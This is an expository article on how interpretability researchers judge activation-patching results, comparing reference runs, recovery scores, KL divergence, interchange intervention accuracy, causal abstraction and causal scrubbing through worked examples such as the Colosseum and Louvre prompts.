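# Agreement with a reference run as a test of interpretability interventions

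## Patched runs, reference runs and what counts as equivalent

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained models compute internally. A language model converts text into vectors of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The numbers each part computes along the way are its activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text and saves some of its activations, then runs it on a second text, replaces the matching activations with the saved ones, and observes how the output changes.

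Judging the result of a patch is harder than producing it. The researcher usually has a hypothesis about what the copied activations carry, and she wants to know whether the patch put the model into the state that the hypothesis describes. She can seldom check that state directly, so she compares the patched run's outputs with those of a run she trusts, the reference run, and takes close agreement as a sign that the intervention worked. How useful that sign is depends on the reference and score she chooses, and on how strong a claim she wants to support.

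### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In the source run, the researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations of interest, such as one layer's output. The base run is the model's ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt, where it favours "Rome". For the patched run, she repeats the base run but replaces that layer's output with the saved Louvre version, and the later layers compute from the mixture. The output is typically somewhere between "Rome" and "Paris". She then patches each of the other layers in the same way. Some papers call the base run the destination, target or recipient run, and the source run the donor run.

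The activations on the Colosseum prompt identify the landmark, but they also carry the information that the sentence is English and that it states a fact about a location. Filling them with zeros (zero replacement) removes all of this, and filling them with an average over many inputs (mean replacement) does much the same. The researcher uses the similar Louvre prompt so that copying from it changes only the landmark. If the researcher had copied from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the same experiment would have traced the language of the prompt. A patch therefore tests only the difference between its two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda's guide warns against conclusions about inputs outside the set of prompts tested.

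### What ground truth would be

For the Colosseum patch, ground truth would be independent knowledge that the overwritten layer holds the landmark's identity and that, after the patch, the later layers look up the Louvre's city as they would in an ordinary run. One could read this off the code of a hand-written program, but a trained model has no such code. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers can work out in advance what their hypothesised algorithm would do after a swap, but they have to run the network to find out what it will do. Even if the two outputs match, the network may have computed its output differently.

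"Equivalent" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the patched run gives the *same answer on this input* as the reference run, for example that both rank "Paris" first. One patched run is enough to test this. A stronger claim is that the two give the *same outputs on all relevant inputs*, meaning every landmark and phrasing the hypothesis covers, and ideally the same whole probability distribution rather than just the same top word. No one can test all of these inputs, so the evidence is always a sample. The strongest claim is that the two perform the *same internal computation*, meaning the patched model reaches its output through the steps the hypothesis describes.

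Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the strongest claim an exact form. One first fixes an alignment, a proposal about which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm, together with a function τ that translates activation values into values of those variables. The algorithm H is then an abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some activations I to values i,

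τ( L with I set to i, run on x ) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

A tiny network from the same paper shows that this test is stricter than checking outputs. The network computes "p and q", and it is right on all four possible inputs. It has two inputs, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, and two hidden units. It adds up the hidden units, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. One proposal is that the first hidden unit stores p. To test it, we can use (false, true) as the base input and (true, true) as the source, and replace the base's value of p with the source's. The algorithm now has true and true, so it outputs "true". In the network, the first hidden unit takes its value from the source input, 0.60, and the second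 keeps its value from the base input, 0.94. Their sum less 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false" and the proposal fails.

The network implemented the algorithm even though the patch failed. Each hidden unit contains a blend of both inputs, but rotating the pair of hidden values by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that each equal one input exactly, and swapping those coordinates produces the predicted results. The failed patch therefore refuted a claim about *where* the network stores p, but not the claim that it implements the algorithm.

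A similar ambiguity arises with circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique on a task when two different subsets each retain nearly the full model's performance on it. When that happens, we cannot determine from retained performance which of the two is the explanation.

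### Four references and two questions

The most common reference is the source run, so the test is whether the patched model responds to the Colosseum prompt as it does to the Louvre prompt. A second option is a run on an edited prompt that contains exactly the change the patch should make. If the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the source prompt is "The Louvre is in the country of", a patch that moves only the landmark should match the run on "The Louvre is in the city of". When the intervention is supposed to change nothing, the natural reference is the intact model's run on the same input. The reference can also be an answer that the researcher computes from the hypothesised algorithm instead of taking it from a run of the model. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of models that apply the same layers repeatedly, uses this kind of reference. If the patch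 brings in a state *e* while the base run keeps its own operation *r*, the next state should be *r(e)*.

The choice of reference run can determine whether a patched run counts as equivalent. In the number-comparison task of *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the patch made the model name a number that was the answer in neither the source run nor the base run.

"Agreement" can refer to transfer or preservation. A transfer test checks whether the patch carried the source run's behaviour into the base run, so the output should change. A preservation test checks whether the intact model's behaviour survives when a researcher keeps a circuit and replaces everything outside it, so the output should stay the same. The literature calls success on a preservation test faithfulness, though some papers, such as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), use the same word for a transfer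 score.

Preserving the model's behavior is also different from doing the task well. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit against the full model's choice rather than the correct label, so a circuit that answers correctly where the model errs counts as a mismatch. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the two goals separately. It uses the area under the curve to measure how well the circuits perform, and the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1 to measure how far they deviate from the model.

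The direction of copying also matters. The clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that becomes active only when A *and* B are both clean. Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If a clean A *or* a clean B is enough to activate C, denoising A alone restores the behaviour and noising A alone has no effect.

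Null results call for caution, because in the "and" case A carries relevant information but denoising it changes nothing. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that introduces non-experts to patching, explains that if the patched output does not change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That inference fails in the "and" case.

A patch can restore the reference output without revealing every component the circuit needs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone fully restores the answer, even though the early component is necessary, because the copied neuron value already reflects that component's output. In the extreme case, copying the model's final state at the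 last position reproduces the source run's next-token output exactly, whatever hypothesis is being tested.

### Four scores on one example

Suppose the three runs give these invented probabilities, with all other words lumped together.

| Run | Rome | Paris | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base ("The Colosseum is in") | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Source ("The Louvre is in"), also the reference | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
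| Patched | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

**Normalised recovery** is the share of the gap between base run and reference run that the patch closes. For any measure m of the output,

recovery = (m(patched) − m(base)) / (m(reference) − m(base)).

A common choice for m is the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Using base-2 logarithms, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is −3 in the base run, +3 in the source run and +1 in the patched run, so recovery is (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 0.67. If m is instead the probability of "Paris", recovery for the same patch is (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 0.71.

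Where measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas an extra 2 on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But they warn that the logit difference can mislead, because a patch that merely damages the computation improves it by lowering the logit of the corrupted run's confident wrong answer. In the example, a patch that scrambled the computation until Rome and Paris were equally likely would have a logit difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.5, despite transferring no information. Looking at each answer's logit separately helps expose such cases.

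**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares whole distributions. For distributions P and Q over possible next tokens y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the example, KL(reference ‖ patched) is 0.17 bits and KL(reference ‖ base) is 2.1 bits, so the patch has removed 92% of the divergence, compared with a recovery of 67% on the logit difference. The order matters, since KL(patched ‖ reference) is 0.23 bits, and papers differ on which run comes first. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) puts the intact model first and the circuit second (its subscript "base" means the intact model, not a base run in the sense used here). *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) puts the patched run first and divides its divergence from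 the base run by its divergence from the source run. That ratio is about 5 here and grows without bound as the patched run approaches the source.

KL is useful because a deviation in either direction raises it. Some components consistently work against the correct answer, so a circuit that omits all of these and half of the helpful ones can seem to recover full performance when measured by logit difference. KL can reveal the mismatch, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also tracks a lot of variation unrelated to the task.

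**Top-answer agreement** is the share of inputs on which the patched run and the reference run rank the same answer first:

agreement = (number of inputs with the same top answer) / (number of inputs).

The patched run ranks "Paris" first, so on this input its agreement is 1 with the source run and 0 with the intact model's run on the Colosseum prompt. These scores would be the same if "Paris" had won by a tiny margin, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such all-or-nothing measures when a researcher is still searching for the components that matter. They consider such measures more suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis.

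**Interchange intervention accuracy**, or IIA, has the form of top-answer agreement with the hypothesised algorithm as the reference. Geiger and colleagues use it as a graded stand-in for their exact condition, which real networks rarely meet:

IIA = (number of patches after which the model's answer equals the algorithm's answer under the same swap) / (number of patches).

To compute it one needs an algorithm. Let the hypothesis be that the model stores the landmark in one place and the kind of answer wanted, city or country, in another, and looks up the answer from the two. Where the prompt names no kind, let the algorithm answer with the city. The researcher patches only the landmark's place. Extending the example to four patches:

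| Base prompt | Source prompt | Source run's answer | Algorithm's answer | Patched run's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The Louvre is in | The Colosseum is in | Rome | Rome | Paris |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Louvre is in the country of | France | Paris | Paris |
| The Louvre is in the country of | The Colosseum is in the city of | Rome | Italy | Italy |

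The patched run matches the algorithm in three of four cases, for an IIA of 0.75, and matches the source run in one, for a top-answer agreement of 0.25. In the last two rows, the hypothesis predicts a different answer from the one the source run gives, so a researcher who compared the patched run only with the source run would count those successes as failures.

A patch can also have an effect other than the predicted one. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which studies how models that take both images and text use spatial facts, specified the expected answer to each swap in advance. None of the 384 trials produced the expected answer. Thirteen answers did change, so the patches had some effect, but they gave no support to the hypothesis.

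### Recovery outside the range from 0 to 1

Normalised recovery cannot be read as a percentage, because it exceeds 1 when the patched run overshoots the reference and falls below 0 when the patch moves the result in the wrong direction. It can take almost any value if the base and reference runs barely differ. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, give three real cases from multiple-choice marketing questions. Their measure is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The reference is the intact model run on the question, and the intact model run on a corrupted version of the question replaces the base run.

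| Question | Reference | Base | Circuit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question 1, the gap between base and reference is only 0.12, so a modest overshoot gives a score above 2. On question 2, the model did *better* on the corrupted question than on the real one. This makes the denominator negative, so a circuit that does worse than the model did on either version scores above 1.

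Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, encountered the problem in a grammar task with the small language model GPT-2. They measured how far recovery was from its ideal value of 1. For one sentence, that distance was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 as they added more. Such extreme values usually occurred when the denominator was near zero. The undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences, so most of the apparent error came from the division.

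Several repairs are in use. Wu and Barez replace recovery with a bounded score,

1 − min( |m(reference) − m(patched)| / |m(reference) − m(base)| , 1 ),

which equals ordinary recovery whenever that lies between 0 and 1 (0.67 for the Colosseum patch) and treats overshooting and undershooting alike. Questions 1 and 3 then both score 0, though one circuit overshot slightly and the other lost the answer altogether, so the bound buys stability by discarding information. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers the plain difference between the model's score and the circuit's, absolute or squared, as one measure of faithfulness. That cannot blow up, but a gap of 0.1 means one thing where base and reference are 0.12 apart and another where they are 0.9 apart. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read values off bar charts, leaves recovery unclipped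 and confirms that no denominator is below one millionth. That check rules out division by zero. It would have let all three of the marketing questions through.

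## Formal arguments about what agreement can establish

If a patch puts the model into the state the hypothesis describes, and the reference run shows what a model in that state outputs, then the patched run must match the reference run. If it does not, the hypothesis is wrong, or the researcher chose the wrong reference or patched the wrong place. A match is less decisive, because a patch can produce the same outputs without putting the model into that state.

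Two imaginary models are tested on four prompts, about the Colosseum and the Circus Maximus in Rome and the Louvre and the Luxembourg Palace in Paris. The first model identifies the landmark and looks up its city. The second has learned only that landmarks beginning with C are in Rome and landmarks beginning with L are in Paris. If a researcher patches the Louvre's activations into the Colosseum run, both models answer "Paris", and they also give identical answers for every other pairing of the four prompts. But the patch transfers the landmark's identity in the first model and only its first letter in the second. Adding more Roman landmarks that begin with C would not expose this difference, but adding the London Eye would, because a patch from that prompt makes the first model answer "London" and the second "Paris".

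We can put a number on how much a match is worth:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | hypothesis true) / P(match | hypothesis false).

With the right reference, a true hypothesis always produces a match, so the value of a match depends on how often a false hypothesis would also produce one. A match doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true if half of the false hypotheses under consideration would pass, and multiplies those odds by a hundred if one in a hundred would. In the landmark example, the first-letter hypothesis always passes, so the test gives no reason to prefer the landmark hypothesis over the first-letter one.

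Even agreement on every possible input would not establish that two systems compute their outputs in the same way. Suppose one network adds three numbers as (a + b) + c and another as a + (b + c). Their outputs never differ, so one has to intervene on the intermediate sum to tell them apart. If each network runs on the base input (1, 2, 3) but its intermediate sum is replaced with the one from the source input (4, 5, 7), the first network adds 9 and 3 to get 12, while the second adds 1 and 12 to get 13.

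### Causal abstraction, exact and graded

Causal abstraction, the framework behind the exact condition given earlier, generalises this test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the parts of that condition. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of network variables and ignores the rest. For each group, a function translates the group's values into values of the matching algorithm variable, and together these functions make up the translation τ. The condition covers the algorithm's intermediate variables as well as its output. It must hold for every intervention I on the network that has a counterpart ω(I) on the algorithm, so a single exception refutes it.

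Checking every case is feasible only for very small systems. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Three possible shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. Replacing one intermediate result with its value from a source input gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and replacing both intermediate results from separate sources gives 531,441. Their code confirms that the condition holds for this network. A language model has far too many possible inputs for such a check. Even a complete check covers only activation values that arise on some real input, so it does not show what the network would do with other values.

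How much an exact match proves also depends on how detailed the algorithm is. Geiger and colleagues represent plain input–output behaviour as an algorithm with two variables, an input that causes an output. Two systems with the same outputs both match that algorithm exactly, however different they are inside. For a circuit, the algorithm has three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether the researcher has cut the connections outside the circuit. Perfect faithfulness shows that the behaviour survives when those connections are cut, but not what the circuit's parts compute, because the algorithm has no variables for them. The translation between the network and the algorithm matters too, because if it can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be made to fit almost any algorithm.

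IIA is one of many possible graded versions of the condition. To build one, a researcher chooses a score for how similar two sets of values are, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the scores:

degree of approximation = statistic, over I drawn from P, of similarity( τ(network under I), algorithm under ω(I) ).

IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. It therefore does not measure disagreement about intermediate values, and successes on some interventions can offset failures on others.

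In the small "p and q" network from Geiger and colleagues' work on finding alignments, the proposal that the first hidden unit stores p failed on one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs. The patched network gives the algorithm's answer on the other 15, so the proposal has an IIA of 0.94 even though it is false under the exact condition.

An average error may also match none of the individual errors. In an example from *Causal Abstraction*, the translation keeps only the last digit of each number, and the simplified model adds last digits without dropping the carry. For 7 + 5, the true sum translates to 2 and the simplified model gives 12, an error of 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 55 give no error and 45 give an error of 10, so the average is 4.5, an error that no pair produces. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Beckers and co-authors to take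 the maximum distance instead of an average. The maximum here is 10, which shows that the simplified model can be badly wrong, but it would also be 10 if only one pair in a hundred failed.

IIA also depends on the distribution P. If the base and source are always the same input, every patch replaces a value with itself and IIA reduces to task accuracy. A test set in which most sources share the base's value for the swapped variable comes close to this, so a high IIA on it mostly shows that the model can do the task.

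### From the average to the single example

The same problem arises with continuous scores. Suppose a patch should raise the logit difference between the right and wrong answers from −1 to 3 on each of four examples, with these invented results:

| Example | Base | Reference | Patched | Recovery | Absolute gap to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 5 | 1.50 | 2 |
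| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.5 |

Mean recovery is 100%, but only because the patch overshoots on the first two examples. The patched run is on average 2.5 away from the reference, and on the fourth example the patch does nothing and the model still gives the wrong answer. The bounded score described earlier, which counts overshooting as an error, averages only 0.375.

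The discrepancy comes from the order of two operations. If *d* is the patched value minus the reference value on one example, then

| mean of d | ≤ mean of | d |,

and the two sides are equal only when no gaps have opposite signs. The mean squared gap makes the missing part explicit:

mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d.

In the table, this is 7.5 = 0 + 7.5. Comparing two averages measures only the first term, so it can show that the averages are equivalent, but it doesn't measure the variance. A claim of per-example equivalence requires both terms to be small.

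KL divergence between the patched and reference runs avoids the cancellation, because it is never negative. If its mean is exactly zero, the two runs have identical output distributions on every input that the average covers. A small mean is less reassuring. Markov's inequality states that for any quantity D that is never negative,

share of inputs with D ≥ t ≤ (mean of D) / t.

If the mean KL divergence is 0.1 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, equal to 1.44 bits), the two runs can diverge by 1 nat or more on up to 10% of inputs. The share reaches 10% when the runs match perfectly on 90% of inputs and diverge by exactly 1 nat on the rest. If the reference run gives "Paris" a probability of 100%, a divergence of 1 nat means that the patched run gives it only 37%. The same mean also allows a divergence of 10 nats on 1% of inputs, which would reduce that probability to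 about 1 in 22,000.

Answers can change at much smaller divergences. The Louvre run from earlier put 0.8 on "Paris", 0.1 on "Rome" and 0.1 on everything else. Moving probability from "Paris" to "Rome" until both have 0.45 produces a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats, and any further shift changes the answer. If every reference run had these probabilities, the answer could change on nearly a third of inputs with a mean KL of 0.1 nats. This is the worst case under Markov's inequality, and most patches will do better. But the mean alone cannot rule it out, so a researcher who wants to claim agreement on single examples has to look at the distribution of divergences.

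### Causal scrubbing

The choice between averages and single examples became a point of dispute over causal scrubbing. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed testing a hypothesis by making all the replacements it permits at once. If the hypothesis is right about which activations are interchangeable, swapping them should leave the model's performance unchanged.

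Their example is a model that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D computes whether at least one check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number do not matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the hypothesis implies that A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. It also implies that C's activation can come from any input.

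Causal scrubbing starts at the output and works backwards. For each activation that is important under the hypothesis, it draws a random input on which the hypothesised variable has the same value as on the original input. For each unimportant activation, it can draw any input from the dataset. It repeats this for everything upstream, so one scrubbed run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. The researcher then compares the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) over many scrubbed runs with the intact model's. Causal scrubbing is therefore a preservation test with the intact model as the reference, whereas IIA tests usually swap in values that should change the answer.

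The test can be demanding. Redwood Research applied it to a small model that checks whether brackets balance. They set the intact model's loss at 100% and the loss with shuffled labels at 0%. Their most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, and two less specific versions recovered 84% and 88%. They also tested a simple account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts B after the next A. It recovered only 35%, and they had to add several pathways to reach 86%.

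A hypothesis can pass the test and still be false or incomplete, as Redwood Research acknowledged from the start. The method cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset, such as the landmark's city and its first letter in the example above. It can also make a model look better than it is. For example, if two parts of a model contribute the same random error, the errors always add up. If a hypothesis allows the algorithm to draw the two parts from different inputs, the errors become independent and the variance of their sum halves. This improvement can hide damage elsewhere.

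In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on synthetic graphs, small hand-specified computations whose true mechanism they knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and they scrubbed it under a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had a loss of about 0, and the loss of the others rose as they got more of the computation wrong. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2. So causal scrubbing can detect a wrong account of the intermediate steps even when that account gives the same final sum.

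Causal scrubbing detects that a hypothesis describes the wrong calculation only if the hypothesis mentions the steps. In one experiment, the graph computed the answer to a yes-or-no question about two digits, and the hypothesis described a different calculation that gives the same answers on the digits tested. The hypothesis's scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. A commenter on the post by Scheurer and colleagues noted that causal scrubbing can separate two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis breaks one of them into its parts, but not if it treats "sort the list" as a single step. Scheurer and colleagues agreed, and said they were concerned about how easily researchers read a particular algorithm into the single step.

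### The cancellation objection

Their more serious objection concerns hypotheses that get the outputs wrong as well. In their main example, the task is to add up a list whose last element is either −1 or +1. The model adds everything correctly but then adds 2, so it is always off by 2. The false hypothesis is that the last element does not matter. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the last element at random:

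| Last element | Replacement | Share of cases | Intact model's error | Scrubbed model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2 |

The average error does not change, and random labels give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Yet the scrubbed model's output differs from the intact model's in half of the cases. Scrubbing improves some predictions and worsens others by the same amount, which Scheurer and colleagues call cancellation.

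Cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, because a perfect prediction cannot improve. Without the extra 2, the intact model's error would be 0 and the scrubbed model's average error would be 1, which would expose the false hypothesis. The balance also depends on the loss function. With squared errors, the intact model in the table would score 4 and the scrubbed model 6. Scheurer and colleagues give another example where the model returns the first of two bits and the hypothesis claims that it returns the second. Their example is less persuasive because the model does no better at its task than random labels, and calculating normalised recovery would mean dividing by zero.

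The replies did not dispute the arithmetic. One of the creators of causal scrubbing responded that the method computes a prediction of the hypothesis and that false hypotheses can make true predictions, and regretted having presented the method as a test of hypotheses. A successful prediction therefore does not establish a hypothesis, though a failed one counts against it. The same person also proposed searching for the permitted set of swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst. Scheurer's team thought that focusing on the worst experiment would avoid their main examples, but expected the result to reveal less about *how* wrong a hypothesis is.

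Other commenters wanted to change the score. One suggested averaging the absolute change in loss on each example, which would be 1 in the table instead of 0. Another proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the intact model's outputs, for instance by KL divergence, instead of comparing each with the labels. A defender of the original score replied that researchers sometimes want to explain only why a model does well on average. They added that a direct comparison would penalise an explanation for not reproducing random interference inside the model, even if that interference does not affect whether the mechanism generalises. The critic answered that something harmless on average in one dataset may matter in another, so an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

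Each side is right about a different claim. Average loss is the relevant quantity if the claim is that a mechanism accounts for the model's average loss on a dataset. But if the claim is that the scrubbed model does the same thing as the intact model, the test fails when cancellation occurs, and only comparing the models on each example can reveal this. Scheurer and colleagues themselves recommend looking at individual samples and report that researchers at Redwood had begun to do so.

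### Coarse outputs and agreement by chance

Scoring each example separately does not help much if the score is too coarse. If the reference run gives "Paris" 99% and "Rome" 1%, and the patched run gives them 51% and 49%, the two runs agree on the top answer, but the KL divergence from the reference to the patched run is 0.62 nats. When there are only two possible answers, wrong interventions will often produce the reference run's answer by luck.

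Agreement can be high even when the patch has no effect. If the base run and the reference run already give the same answer on 70% of inputs, a patch that changes nothing scores 70%. A score of 85% then looks better than it is. One correction rescales agreement so that the ineffective patch scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

corrected agreement = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A is the patched run's agreement with the reference and A₀ is the base run's. Here it gives (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two human raters, although kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category.

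Very different patches can have the same corrected score of 0.5. On 100 inputs, one patch might fix 15 of the 30 disagreements and leave the other 70 answers unchanged. Another might fix all 30 but break 15 answers that already matched the reference. Both score 85% before correction and 0.5 after it, but only the second has a side effect. Reporting the initially agreeing and disagreeing inputs separately reveals this difference. It also helps when A₀ is close to 1, because the small denominator then makes the corrected score unstable in the same way as normalised recovery.

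The baseline has to suit the test. In a preservation test, the agreement that remains when the researcher replaces everything, including the circuit, is a better choice for A₀ than the agreement under a patch that changes nothing. Such a patch matches the intact model perfectly, which would make the denominator zero. For IIA, the baseline is how often the unpatched base run already gives the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap. In the "p and q" network this happens on 12 of the 16 pairs, because most swaps should leave the answer at "false". Correcting for this baseline lowers the failed proposal's IIA from 0.94 to 0.75.

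## Experiments that change the reference run

A score measures distance from a reference run, so it is useful only if the reference shows what a successful patch would produce. The source run often doesn't, because its output depends on the whole source prompt, while most patches should carry over only one part of it. In each of these three experiments, the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither the base run nor the source run gives.

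| Study | Base prompt | Source prompt | Base answer | Source answer | Predicted answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* | Start at 10, set to 2, add 3 | Start at 10, add 2, remove 1 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* | Maximum of 12 and 61 | Maximum of 99 and 61 | 61 | 99 | 12 |
| *MIB* | 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 42 | 77 | 32 |

### A state swap that should give 15

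The first row comes from the study of spatial facts, although this experiment's prompts contain only text. The hypothesis is that the activation at one token holds the counter's value after the first action, which is 2 in the base run and 12 in the source run. If the patch transfers the 12, the base prompt's second action should add 3 and give 15. An answer of 11 would mean that the patch had transferred the source run's final result instead.

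*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* tested 16 pairs of prompts on Qwen3.5-9B, at eight layers and three token positions. No pair gave the predicted answer in any of the 24 combinations of layer and position. With the source run as the reference, the study would have counted 24 successes in 384 trials. But that count includes cases where the model already gave the source's answer before the patch. A single pair whose two prompts had the same answer would be enough to produce 24 matches.

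The same problem can affect computed answers. When the study patched from randomly chosen sources, the model gave the answer predicted from the source in 16 of 112 trials. Patching changed only one of the 112 answers, so at least 15 of the 16 matches were answers the model also gave without patching.

The null result is harder to interpret. The study lacks the most useful control for a null result, a patch at the same positions that is known to change the answer. Its control patches left at least 97% of answers unchanged. The information may have been spread over several tokens, or a patch at a single token may have been too weak to matter, so the study limits its negative conclusion to the single-token hypothesis it tested. The study also lacks a control in which the source prompt contains the same number, but as an irrelevant entry. This would show whether a hit depended on the number's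 role as the counter's value or just on its presence, and would matter more if there had been any hits.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes a control of this kind in its test of whether a model that applies its layers in repeated loops uses the intermediate sum a + b to reach a one-digit answer. With the answer held fixed, the patch for a + b hit its target in only 0.3% of pairs. When the researchers patched the answer itself at the end of the third loop, the model switched to the source's digit in 90% of pairs. A small patch at that position can therefore steer the output, which makes the failure of the a + b patch more informative. A null result for a + b is weak evidence at the end of the second loop, where the answer patch worked in only 33% of pairs because later loops restored the base run's digit in most of the others.

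### An answer that copying cannot produce

The comparison-task study chose its prompts so that a patch could not succeed by copying the source's answer. It asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. Each test uses three numbers, a > b > r. The source prompt compares a with b, and the base prompt replaces a with r. In the table's example, a is 99, b is 61 and r is 12.

The model's answer then distinguishes three outcomes. If the patch does nothing, the model still answers 61. If the patch copies the source's value into the output, the model answers 99. If the patch changes only the magnitude that the model uses for the comparison, the model should judge the first number to be larger and answer 12, the first number in the base prompt. The model answered 12 in this example, and copying 99 from the source run would not have raised the score for 12. On held-out two-digit examples,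 patching a single direction in the activations at the first number gave the predicted answer 94% of the time.

Even with the right target, the scoring rule can count wrong answers as correct. Qwen2.5 writes numbers one digit at a time, and the main score in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* checks only the first digit. In one case the source numbers were (55, 70) and the base numbers (55, 33), and the researchers replaced the whole activation at the last digit of the second number. The model answered 30, which combines the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. First-digit scoring counts this as a success. The paper also scored the full number for its main directions and found very similar results, so checking only the first digit made little difference to those claims.

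The source run cannot define 100% normalised recovery here either, because the study measures the logit difference between r and b, and r is not a possible answer to the source prompt. The study therefore uses the source run only to set a rough scale, a gap of 10 to 13 logits on average, so a full effect need not score exactly 1.

### Using an algorithm to compute the target

*MIB* extends this approach to several tasks by writing each hypothesis as a small algorithm. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model computes whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not. The algorithm runs on 17 + 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, so it leaves out the extra ten and returns 32. The model passes if patching the activations aligned with the carry also makes it answer 32.

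On this task, distributed alignment search, a method that uses the algorithm's answers to learn which directions to patch, reached an IIA of 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. These modest scores could mean that the models do not use a separate carry variable, or that the method failed to find one.

The multiple-choice tasks show that one pair of prompts can require different targets for different hypotheses. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the correct one is fourth, while the source prompt labels its options W to Z and the correct one is second. If the patch transfers the *position* of the correct option, the model should answer B, the second label in the base prompt. If it transfers the answer *letter*, the model should answer X, as in the source run. The source run is therefore the right reference only for the letter hypothesis.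 On a set of easy school science questions, distributed alignment search reached 84% for the position and 99% for the letter at the best layers of Llama-3.1.

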